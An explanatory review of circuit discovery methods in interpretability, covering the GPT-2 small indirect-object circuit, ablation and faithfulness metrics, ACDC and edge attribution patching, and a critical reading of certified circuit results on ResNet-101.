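# How reliable are circuit discovery methods for neural networks?

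## What a circuit is and how its faithfulness is measured

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A circuit is a small part of the network that produces, or is claimed to produce, one particular behaviour. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), researchers traced the early circuits in language models by hand, disturbing one component after another and working back from the output. This is slow even for a small model, and automatic methods now do much of the search.

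Circuit discovery methods do not always agree, and in an ordinary trained network nobody knows the true circuit beforehand. Researchers therefore keep the proposed circuit, switch off the rest of the network and measure how well the behaviour is preserved, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Most of the evidence on whether circuit discovery works comes from this test or from comparing a new circuit with one that people already trust.

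### A network as a graph

To cut a piece out of a network, researchers have to decide what the pieces are. They treat the network as a graph, in which each node is a component that computes something and each edge carries one node's output to another. In an image classifier, the nodes can be single neurons or channels, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter across the image. In a language model, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers.

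Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed thinking of that vector as a running sum, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for the token itself. Every component then reads the stream, computes something and adds its result. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. At any depth, then:

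stream = embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

After the last layer, the model turns the final sum into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token.

Because the input to each component is a sum, an experimenter can remove or replace one term without changing the others. So every component has an edge to every later component. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, although the model has only 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. The count is high partly because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine where the head looks, and the value determines what it copies.

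Removing a node takes its output away from every later component, while removing an edge takes it away only from the component at the far end of that edge, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). A list of edges also describes a circuit more fully than a list of nodes, because two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

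### The indirect object circuit

Much of the research on circuits in language models uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does it. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

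The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. To find the heads that do this, Wang and colleagues took each head in turn, replaced the signal on its direct route to the output with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. They then looked one stage upstream for the heads that fed into the ones they had just found. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In a label such as 9.6, the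 9 is the layer and the 6 is the head, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as one that follows "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name occurred before and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by looking up the previous token heads' mark |
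| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but push their logits down |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

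The S-inhibition heads pass on a signal that combines the identity of the repeated name with the position where it first appeared. When the researchers tested the two against each other, position had more than twice the effect.

The negative and backup name movers make the circuit awkward to define. Knocking out a negative name mover's direct contribution improves the model's performance on IOI. The researchers speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Whether they belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates two aims that earlier work often mixed. One is to find the components that help the model do a task. The other is to explain all of the model's behavior by finding every component with a strong effect on the task, helpful or harmful.

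Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had missed nothing, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Some of these heads closely resemble name movers, but others copy both names, or mostly the wrong one. The researchers kept eight of them, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary, so the boundary of even this carefully studied circuit depends on judgement. They suspect that the backups arise from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this.

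The circuit also excludes the MLP layers. Knocking out any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour. The 26 heads therefore perform the task with the MLP layers still running normally.

IOI has still become the standard test case. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely used task for circuit discovery. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) still used a 963-edge version of the published circuit as a reference.

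### Switching off the rest of the model

An ablation replaces a component's signal with one that carries less information about the task. There are several candidates for the replacement.

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, replaces a component's output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value, and if the output is normally close to some other number, later components may depend on that number. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they replaced it with zero.

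Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs. Averaging erases whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, and the circuit has to detect that repetition. An average over IOI sentences would preserve this information, so the researchers instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

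Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with its value on one other input. Researchers usually pair a clean input, the ordinary test sentence, with a corrupted input that resembles it as closely as possible but lacks the information the task needs. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "John" and "Mary" about equally likely continuations. For subject–verb agreement, they pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which changes the correct verb from "are" to "is".

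Activation patching copies a signal from one run of the model into another. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe three runs: one on the clean input, one on the corrupted input, and one in which the experimenter swaps in one component's stored signal and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. Patching a corrupted signal into a clean run shows whether the component is necessary for the answer, while patching a clean signal into a corrupted run shows whether it is enough to restore the answer.

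Testing a whole circuit works the same way with many edges at once. Hanna and colleagues first run the model on the corrupted input and store the output z′(u) of every node u. Then they run it on the clean input, but change what each node v receives:

input to v = sum over all earlier nodes u of [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ]

Here i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. The term z(u) is u's output in the current run, which corrupted signals from upstream may already have changed. The computation is a normal run on the clean input if the circuit contains every edge, and a run on the corrupted input if it contains none.

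The choice of replacement values also affects what a circuit must do to count as faithful. Zero ablation removes even the information that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation over similar sentences preserves it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task.

### The faithfulness score

Let m be the logit difference, averaged over the test prompts. Write N for the full model, C for the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ for the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. The usual definition is then:

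faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Mueller and colleagues adopted this form for their benchmark because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and a score of 1 means it has the same logit difference as the full model. Hanna and colleagues use the same ratio in different notation, and *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) still uses it.

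Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −2 in the empty circuit. We expect a negative value when the corrupted sentence has the opposite answer (such as one ending "Mary gave an apple to"), because the fully ablated model then gives "John" the higher logit. If the circuit's logit difference is 2.5, its faithfulness is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, meaning that it recovers three quarters of the distance between the empty circuit and the full model.

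The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit that keeps the name movers but drops the negative name movers can favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, and with a logit difference of 5.2 it would score 1.2. A circuit made mostly of components that push towards the wrong name can score lower than the empty circuit, and with a logit difference of −3 it would score about −0.17. If the goal is to explain the model, a score of 1.2 is as far off as 0.8, though it may be welcome if the goal is only to find the parts that help with the task.

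Some published figures use a different formula. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, based on a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56. They do not subtract a baseline for the empty circuit. In the worked example above, their method would give the circuit a score of 2.5 / 4, or 0.625, instead of 0.75.

Other studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just the two names, depart from the model's. A perfect match scores 0. A cruder measure is how often the circuit and the model give the same answer. Using resampling ablation, Geng and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on 99% of unseen prompts. This is compatible with the 87% figure, because a circuit can lose some of the model's margin between the two names and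 still rank the correct name first.

### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each circuit is perfectly faithful alone, but an explanation that mentions only one is wrong about the model. Removing that circuit reveals the error, because the model still produces the answer.

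They therefore ask for two further properties. A circuit is complete if it and the full model stay alike when both lose the same parts: for every subset K of the circuit, the logit difference of the circuit without K should be close to that of the model without K. It is minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant, so that for each component there is some set of others whose removal makes this one matter. (Minimality has stricter, formal versions as well.)

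Completeness is hard to check because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps between circuit and model. But a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's entire logit difference, so the published circuit fails the completeness test in the worst case. It did better on minimality, where every head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference.

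A comparison in the same paper shows that a circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. The researchers built a naive circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the full 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. The naive circuit looked clearly worse only when they knocked out random sets or whole groups of heads, because the model had backup heads to compensate and the naive circuit had none.

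Automatic methods rarely get even this much scrutiny. According to Mueller and colleagues, nobody can feasibly compute completeness without already knowing which components are relevant. One substitute is to remove the circuit and see whether the rest of the model fails. They doubt that this test is a good signal, because removing only part of a circuit is often enough to break the behaviour, so a failure does not show that the circuit was complete.

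### Scoring and selecting

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition between circuit discovery methods. It describes the typical method as two stages, first scoring all the components of the graph and then selecting some of them as the circuit.

How edges are selected can matter as much as how they are scored. The simplest rule keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search, which builds the circuit step by step. With both rules, they ranked edges by the absolute value of their scores, because keeping only the largest positive scores would have produced a circuit that performs better but lacks the components with a strong negative effect. They also deleted any node left without incoming or outgoing edges. A node with no incoming edges receives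 only corrupted signals, so keeping it adds nothing.

The methods fall into three families. Ranking methods score each component, for example by its activation or a gradient-based estimate of its effect, and keep the top K. Stepwise removal methods work back from the output, ablating one edge at a time and discarding it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced one such method, ACDC. Learned-mask methods attach an adjustable switch to every component and train all the switches together, with a reward for matching the full model and a penalty for each component that stays on.

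The families of methods differ in which other components are already removed when they test one. A ranking usually scores each component with all the others still in place. Where two routes run in parallel, removing either one barely changes the output, so both can get low scores even though removing the pair would destroy the behaviour. Stepwise removal would drop whichever route it tests first, making the other indispensable, so the order of testing can decide the result. Learned masks are adjusted for both routes at once, but the penalty on size favours keeping only one.

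## Ranking neurons by activation or relevance in image classifiers

Ranking methods are common in work on image classifiers, many of which are convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map of how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each location. Later filters combine these channels, and a final layer converts the last channels into a score for each class.

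### Choosing a score

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) wanted to automate diagrams that other researchers had drawn by hand. One diagram showed a car detector built from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, but did not show how much of the detector's behaviour those few connections explained. Hamblin and colleagues therefore took a single filter, treated its activation f as the output to explain, and searched for the kernels it depends on. A kernel is the part of a filter that reads one incoming channel, so it is an edge in the network's graph.

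The comparison covered four scores for ranking kernels. Magnitude is the average size of a kernel's weights, and it needs no images. The other three use gradients and come from research on shrinking networks. ActGrad averages |a · ∂f/∂a| over positions in the image, where a is the kernel's output at each position. SNIP does the same with the kernel's weights instead of its output. FORCE repeats SNIP in rounds, removing some kernels and scoring the rest again, because a score computed in the full network may be wrong once most of the network has been removed.

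A neuron's activation a measures how strongly it responds, and multiplying a by the gradient ∂f/∂a estimates how much that response affects the output f. The gradient is the rise in f per unit increase in a, so if f were linear in a, setting a to zero would lower f by exactly a · ∂f/∂a.

The researchers tested each score on 60 filters in each of five networks, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each of the dataset's 1,000 classes. They kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels and correlated the pruned filter's activations with the original's. All three gradient scores beat magnitude and did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places, so rescoring after each round of removals brought no clear gain in these tests. One filter had 12,864 upstream kernels, and its activations stayed highly correlated with the original's when only 13 of them were kept. Other filters degraded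 quickly as kernels were removed.

This test is lenient in some ways, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the activations and the kernels were chosen and tested on the same images. But because the images cover every class, a circuit scores well only if its activations are also low on images where the original filter's are low.

### Top-K circuits for a whole class

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, look for the circuit behind a whole class. Their main network is ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers trained on ImageNet. The components are the channels that leave its four main blocks, 3,840 in total. For each of 100 randomly chosen classes, the baseline method works like this:

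1. Run the network on 50 images of the class.
2. Give every channel a score.
3. In each block, keep the fraction K of channels with the highest scores.
4. Set all the other channels to zero and count how often the network still names the right class.

The researchers call the result of the last step, averaged over classes, the circuit's accuracy. They repeat the procedure with three scores: activation, relevance and rank. Activation is the channel's mean strength over the images. Relevance is a mean attribution score, which uses gradients to estimate how much the channel contributes to the output. Rank comes from ordering the channels by activation within each image and then combining the orders, so a few images with extreme activations cannot determine the result.

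Activation and rank measure how strongly a channel responds and ignore what the network does with the response. In ResNet-101, the score for class c is a weighted sum over the channels of the last block, each averaged across the image:

score(c) = b(c) + sum over channels k of [ w(c,k) · a(k) ]

Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.01, while another has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2. The first adds 0.1 to the class score and the second adds 2, so the less active channel has 20 times the effect. A strongly active channel can also raise every class score by the same amount, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Relevance accounts for the weights through the gradient, but in the earlier blocks it only approximates a channel's effect, because the layers between those blocks and the output are not linear.

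### Deleting examples and counting votes

A top-K rule always keeps the same fraction of channels, so changing a few of the 50 images can add or remove channels near the cut-off. Anani and colleagues proposed a remedy that works with any discovery method. They delete each image with probability p_del, run the method on the remaining images, and record which channels it keeps. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each channel is kept.

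The procedure certifies a channel as part of the circuit if its probability of being selected is above a threshold τ, and as outside the circuit if its probability of being left out is above τ. Otherwise it abstains, which also excludes the channel from the circuit.

A thousand runs can only estimate these probabilities. The method therefore uses one batch of runs to guess each channel's status and a fresh batch to test the guess, correcting for testing 3,840 channels at once. With τ at 0.95 and at most a 0.1% chance of any error, a channel needs roughly 980 of the 1,000 votes. This adds little computation, because the program stores each image's scores and only recombines them. Finding the circuit for one class takes 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single run of the baseline.

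The certificate comes with a radius r. This is the number of edits to the image set (additions, removals or swaps) that cannot overturn a certified decision:

r = floor( log(1.5 − τ) / log(p_del) )

Suppose someone edits r images. A run deletes all of them with probability p_del^r, and in that case the edits don't affect its result. The edits can therefore change a channel's probability of selection by at most 1 − p_del^r. A probability above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least 1/2, and solving for r gives the formula.

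The main experiments on images used τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6. The ratio of ln 0.55 (−0.598) to ln 0.6 (−0.511) is 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers a single edit to a set of 50 images.

A larger radius requires more deletion, and therefore more images. With τ still at 0.95, a radius of 59 needs p_del = 0.99, which leaves an average of half an image out of 50. Certified circuits at that radius were poor with 50 images per class, but with 1,000 they beat the baseline on all five test datasets.

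### What the guarantee covers

Anani and colleagues prove that a majority of runs will still select each certified channel after an edit within the radius. This is weaker than their description of the certified circuit as provably unchanged by such edits. In the example above, one edit could lower a channel's probability of selection from just over 0.95 to 0.55. That is still a majority, but it is far below the threshold, so the procedure would abstain and drop the channel. An edit could also add a channel that had narrowly missed the threshold to the circuit.

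A stable circuit can still be wrong. The magnitude score that Hamblin and colleagues tried does not depend on the images, so every run would select the same kernels and the procedure would certify all of them at any radius. Yet magnitude did worse than all three gradient scores. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in language models in *Faithfulness to Refusal*: mean activation ranks neurons almost identically from one data sample to the next, but the ranking does not track their causal importance.

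Anani and colleagues argue that abstaining removes spurious features. In one of their examples, the certified circuit keeps neurons that respond to teeth and drops those that respond to bird cues. This could work for a cue that appears in only some of the images, but the vote would keep neurons that respond to a cue in nearly all of them. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao et al., 2019) describes classifiers that associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

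It is also unclear whether a circuit should exclude such cues. If a model uses snow to recognise shovels, an accurate account of the model has to include the snow.

### Results on ResNet-101

The researchers found circuits on ordinary ImageNet pictures and tested them on those same pictures and on four shifted datasets. OOD-CV puts objects in unfamiliar settings, poses and weather, and covers only six of the classes. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers get wrong. The images from ImageNet-C are blurred. ImageNet-O contains pictures of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the peak accuracy of the baseline circuit, then that of the certified circuit.

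| Test images | Full model | Relevance | Activation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.81 → 0.82 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.20 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.28 |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 → 0.93 | 0.36 → 0.54 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
| ImageNet-C (blur) | 0.57 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.67 → 0.69 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.89 |

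On ImageNet, the best baseline circuits kept 70% of the channels for all three scores. After certification, the best circuits kept 34% with relevance, 50% with activation and 59% with rank. Certification therefore helps a lot with relevance and much less with the other two scores. With rank, the gains are between one and four points, and the gain on OOD-CV is not statistically significant.

Each figure is the best over all circuit sizes, chosen separately for each dataset, which inflates the scores of both the baseline and the certified circuits. The baseline scores also changed between versions of *Certified Circuits*. In the March 2026 preprint, the rank baseline scored 0.47 on ImageNet, so certification appeared to improve the score by 76%. In the later version, that baseline scores 0.81 and the improvement is about 2%. The gain reported in the abstract also fell, from 91% in the preprint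 to 56% in the ICML version.

One control tests whether certification helps beyond averaging many runs. It keeps every channel that more than half of the 1,000 runs selected, without certification's stricter threshold. These majority-vote circuits did better than the baseline but clearly worse than the certified ones on all five datasets. The stricter threshold therefore improves on averaging alone, at least by this measure.

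They also repeated the procedure 40 times with new random deletions. Circuits for the same class had a mean Jaccard index of 0.973, meaning that about 97% of the channels in either circuit were in both, so 1,000 runs are enough to make the vote stable. Every repetition used the same 50 images, so this is little evidence of robustness to new data. To test that, the researchers searched for circuits again on the shifted datasets. The certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet counterparts than the baseline circuits did with theirs, except on ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely between classes.

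On ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, certification made little difference. The certified method's peak accuracy stayed within about two points of the baseline's on every dataset, and both methods peaked with small circuits. The result may depend on which components were removed, since these differed from the ones in the ResNet experiment. In the transformer, the researchers removed only channels that MLP layers add to the residual stream, so everything else in the stream passed through, whereas a zeroed channel at the end of a ResNet block carries nothing forward.

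### Accuracy far above the full model's

The most striking result in the table is on ImageNet-A, where the full model is right 7% of the time and the certified relevance circuits are right 94% of the time. The full model's low score is expected, because Hendrycks and colleagues built the dataset by collecting photographs of ImageNet classes and removing every one that a similar network, ResNet-50, classified correctly.

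A circuit is supposed to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes. If the circuit is right on 94% of images and the model on 7%, the two must disagree on at least 87% of them, so the circuit fails the definition of faithfulness used for language models. Anani and colleagues define their measure, sufficiency, as whether the circuit preserves the model's prediction, but they compute it against the true label.

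They interpret this result as showing that the circuit has isolated the features that belong to the class, and that these features transfer to harder pictures once the unstable neurons are gone. But the circuit may instead be biased toward predicting its own class. They tested each class circuit for accuracy on images of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every picture "goldfish" would get a perfect score on goldfish.

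The formula for the class score shows how a circuit could behave this way. The top-K rule keeps the channels that respond most, or contribute most, on images of class c, and deletes many channels that support other classes. When the circuit is given an image from another class, little is left to raise the correct class's score, so c can score highest. The accuracy curves fit this explanation. As K grows, accuracy rises and then falls, and the researchers attribute the fall to competing features that return in larger circuits.

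The results across datasets also suggest that the certified relevance circuits don't depend on what is in the picture. Their accuracy stays between 0.92 and 0.98, while the full model's ranges from 0.07 to 0.81. If the circuits did depend on what was in the picture, their accuracy should vary more from one dataset to another.

In the March preprint, the researchers measured how often each circuit correctly classified images from outside its class. The full model was correct on 83% of them, the baseline relevance circuits on 67% and the certified circuits on 1%. The researchers take this drop as proof that the certified circuits are specific to their class. However, a circuit that always answered with its own class would score 0%, so this test doesn't separate specific circuits from biased ones. The preprint doesn't report how often circuits give false alarms, for example when the goldfish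 circuit answers "goldfish" for a picture of something else.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from pictures of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, choosing those that ResNet-50 confidently placed in one of the classes. None of the network's labels is correct for these pictures, so an accuracy of 0.81 must measure something other than correct classification. In *imagenet-o*, a public copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, one folder has the ImageNet code for doormats but contains pictures of a baseball glove, a microprocessor, a printed circuit and some shoulder patches. The folder is evidently named after the class that ResNet-50 wrongly predicted.

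If Anani and colleagues used the folder names as labels, which is the natural reading of their scores, then the ImageNet-O row of the table counts errors. The full model makes this error on 81% of the pictures and the certified relevance circuits make it on 98%, which Anani and colleagues present as an improvement. The pictures were selected to be confusing, so the rates on ordinary pictures of other classes could be lower. I would not treat any of the accuracies in the table as evidence of faithfulness without a proper count of false positives.

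### Tests that are harder to pass by bias

The same paper's language experiments are less prone to this problem. Anani and colleagues applied their procedure to GPT-2 small using EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that scores edges instead of neurons. The tasks were IOI, a harder version of IOI with longer prompts, and Greater-Than, which asks for the year that follows a given one. The correct name or year changes from prompt to prompt, so a circuit that always gave one answer would fail.

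They found circuits on 100 prompts per task and tested them on 100 new prompts of the same kind and 100 with added distractions. On IOI and Greater-Than, both the certified and the plain EAP-IG circuits reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones used between a tenth and half as many edges. Peak accuracy differed only on the harder IOI task with distractions, where the certified circuit reached 91% with about 30% of the edges, against 85% for EAP-IG. The researchers picked the settings with the best peak accuracy for each test, so this small difference may partly reflect that choice.

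Some of these circuits have a certified radius of 59, compared with 1 on images. A radius of 59 requires deleting 99% of the prompts, which leaves each run with an average of one prompt out of 100. An edge can pass only if it ranks highly on almost any single prompt. That is plausible for prompts built from templates, which differ in little more than names and places, but would be much harder for photographs.

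For images, *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test of bias. It looked for circuits of edges in two vision transformers by removing edges one at a time, as ACDC does. Instead of setting the removed edges to zero, it used resampling, which replaced their values with those from a corrupted input. This input was a copy of the picture in which software had replaced the object with plausible background.

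Żukowska and colleagues again mainly measure accuracy on the circuit's own class, which has the same weakness. But they also merged the circuits of two classes and report that the combined circuit could classify images from both without further training. A combined circuit that favoured one class regardless of the picture would misclassify images from the other class. The test does not rule out that each individual circuit is biased when it runs alone.

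They also intervened on circuits to change the model's behaviour. Writing the name of one object on a picture of another can fool OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. With large lettering, this worked 39.1% of the time. The researchers found a circuit for the effect, and suppressing the signal along its edges cut the success rate to 2.8%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing randomly chosen edges was much less effective. This is better evidence that a circuit matters to the model than accuracy on one class, since it depends on a specific change in behaviour and has a control.

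Żukowska and colleagues measured stability by finding 20 circuits per class, each from a different set of 128 images. Two circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard index between 0.6 and 0.8, and the overlap grew with the number of images. On the supervised transformer, the circuits gave nearly perfect accuracy for the class with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and EAP, which relies on a single gradient, did little better than removing edges at random.

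## Gradient scores compared with removing edges one at a time

In the vision transformers that Żukowska and colleagues studied, removing edges one at a time gave far smaller circuits than gradient scores did. For language models, however, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) had reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that a gradient score did better overall than removing edges one at a time, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The two studies used different models and tests of success. The methods also make different mistakes, which are easiest to see in functions with only one or two inputs.

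### How ACDC removes edges

ACDC, the stepwise method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output. Start with a circuit H that contains every edge.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn, beginning with those from the latest layers. Replace the edge's signal with its corrupted value and run the model on the clean prompts.
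4. If the output barely changes, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

"Barely" depends on a threshold τ that the user sets. With G as the full model, ACDC removes an edge if

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

ACDC therefore tests each edge in a model that already lacks the edges it has removed. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs cannot affect the model's output, so ACDC also removes its incoming edges when it reaches them.

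The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. Ten thousand removals that each raised the divergence by 0.0001 would together raise it by 1. A user who wants a circuit of a certain size or faithfulness has to repeat the search at several thresholds.

Every test needs a new run of the model over the whole set of prompts, so a search on GPT-2 small takes about 32,000 runs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes longer. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues write that it grows exponentially, which overstates the problem.

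In its best result, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges for the Greater-Than task. Other researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit.

Other results depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, tested it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit is certain. ACDC did poorly when it replaced signals with corrupted ones, but with zero ablation it recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold above zero. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers with the logit difference as its measure, because removing one of these heads improves that measure. With KL divergence, ACDC kept them only at very small thresholds.

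### Estimating all the edges at once

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, a shortcut that uses a gradient to estimate the results of activation patching. Syed and colleagues applied the idea to edges and called the method Edge Attribution Patching (EAP).

Let L be the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference. For an edge from u to v, let z(u) be u's output on the clean prompt and z′(u) its output on the corrupted one. EAP estimates the change in L from corrupting that edge as

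score(u,v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · gradient of L with respect to v's input

The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This is a first-order estimate because it uses the slope of L at the clean input and treats that slope as constant up to the corrupted value.

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every node's input. That input is the sum of the signals from the node's incoming edges, so a small change in one signal has the same effect as an equal change in the total, and all the edges into a node share the same gradient. Edge attribution patching (EAP) therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, plus one multiplication per edge, which takes little compute. It then averages the scores over the prompts, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top K.

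EAP can't use the KL divergence from the full model as L. That divergence is zero when nothing has been ablated and is never negative, so the clean input is a minimum. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every edge would score zero.

Syed and colleagues compared gradient scores with activation patching in a small four-layer model that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation (the Docstring task). The scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and they tended to be about twice as large as those effects. For the worst outliers, the researchers moved the edge's signal gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change.

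### When the slope misleads

The opposite error occurs when the output is flat near the clean value. Take the function

f(x) = min(1, 2x)

with a clean input of x = 1 and a corrupted input of x = 0. Corrupting x lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But f is flat for every x above 0.5. The gradient at x = 1 is 0, and the score is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0. A ranking by this score would discard the only input the function has. This problem is called saturation, because the output has already reached its ceiling.

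Hanna and colleagues addressed this with an existing method called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the corrupted input to the clean one. In this example, the gradient is 2 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1. Multiplying that by the difference in x gives the correct size of the effect.

Their method, EAP-IG, approximates this average with m steps. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, runs the model on each blend, and replaces the single gradient in the EAP score with the average:

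average gradient = (1/m) × sum over k = 1 to m of the gradient at v's input when the model runs on s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)

Here, s stands for the clean prompt's embeddings and s′ for the corrupted prompt's. With m = 1, the only blend is the clean prompt, so the method reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5. In the example, the five steps fall at x = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with gradients of 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The estimate is 0.8, close enough to keep x near the top of a ranking. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because most of the blended prompts have a non-zero gradient.

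In the toy function, x is the input itself, so the exact path average always gives the right answer. For an edge deep inside a transformer, the average can be wrong because blending the prompts changes every other component's signal at the same time. Activation patching changes one edge and leaves the other signals clean unless they depend on it. Hanna and colleagues indeed found that EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, but EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the measured effects on all six of their tasks, with correlations above 0.8.

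The intermediate steps may not matter much either. A simpler variant averages two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the fully corrupted prompt. In the toy example, it gives (0 + 2) / 2 = 1. On GPT-2 small, EAP-IG beat this variant on only one of the six tasks.

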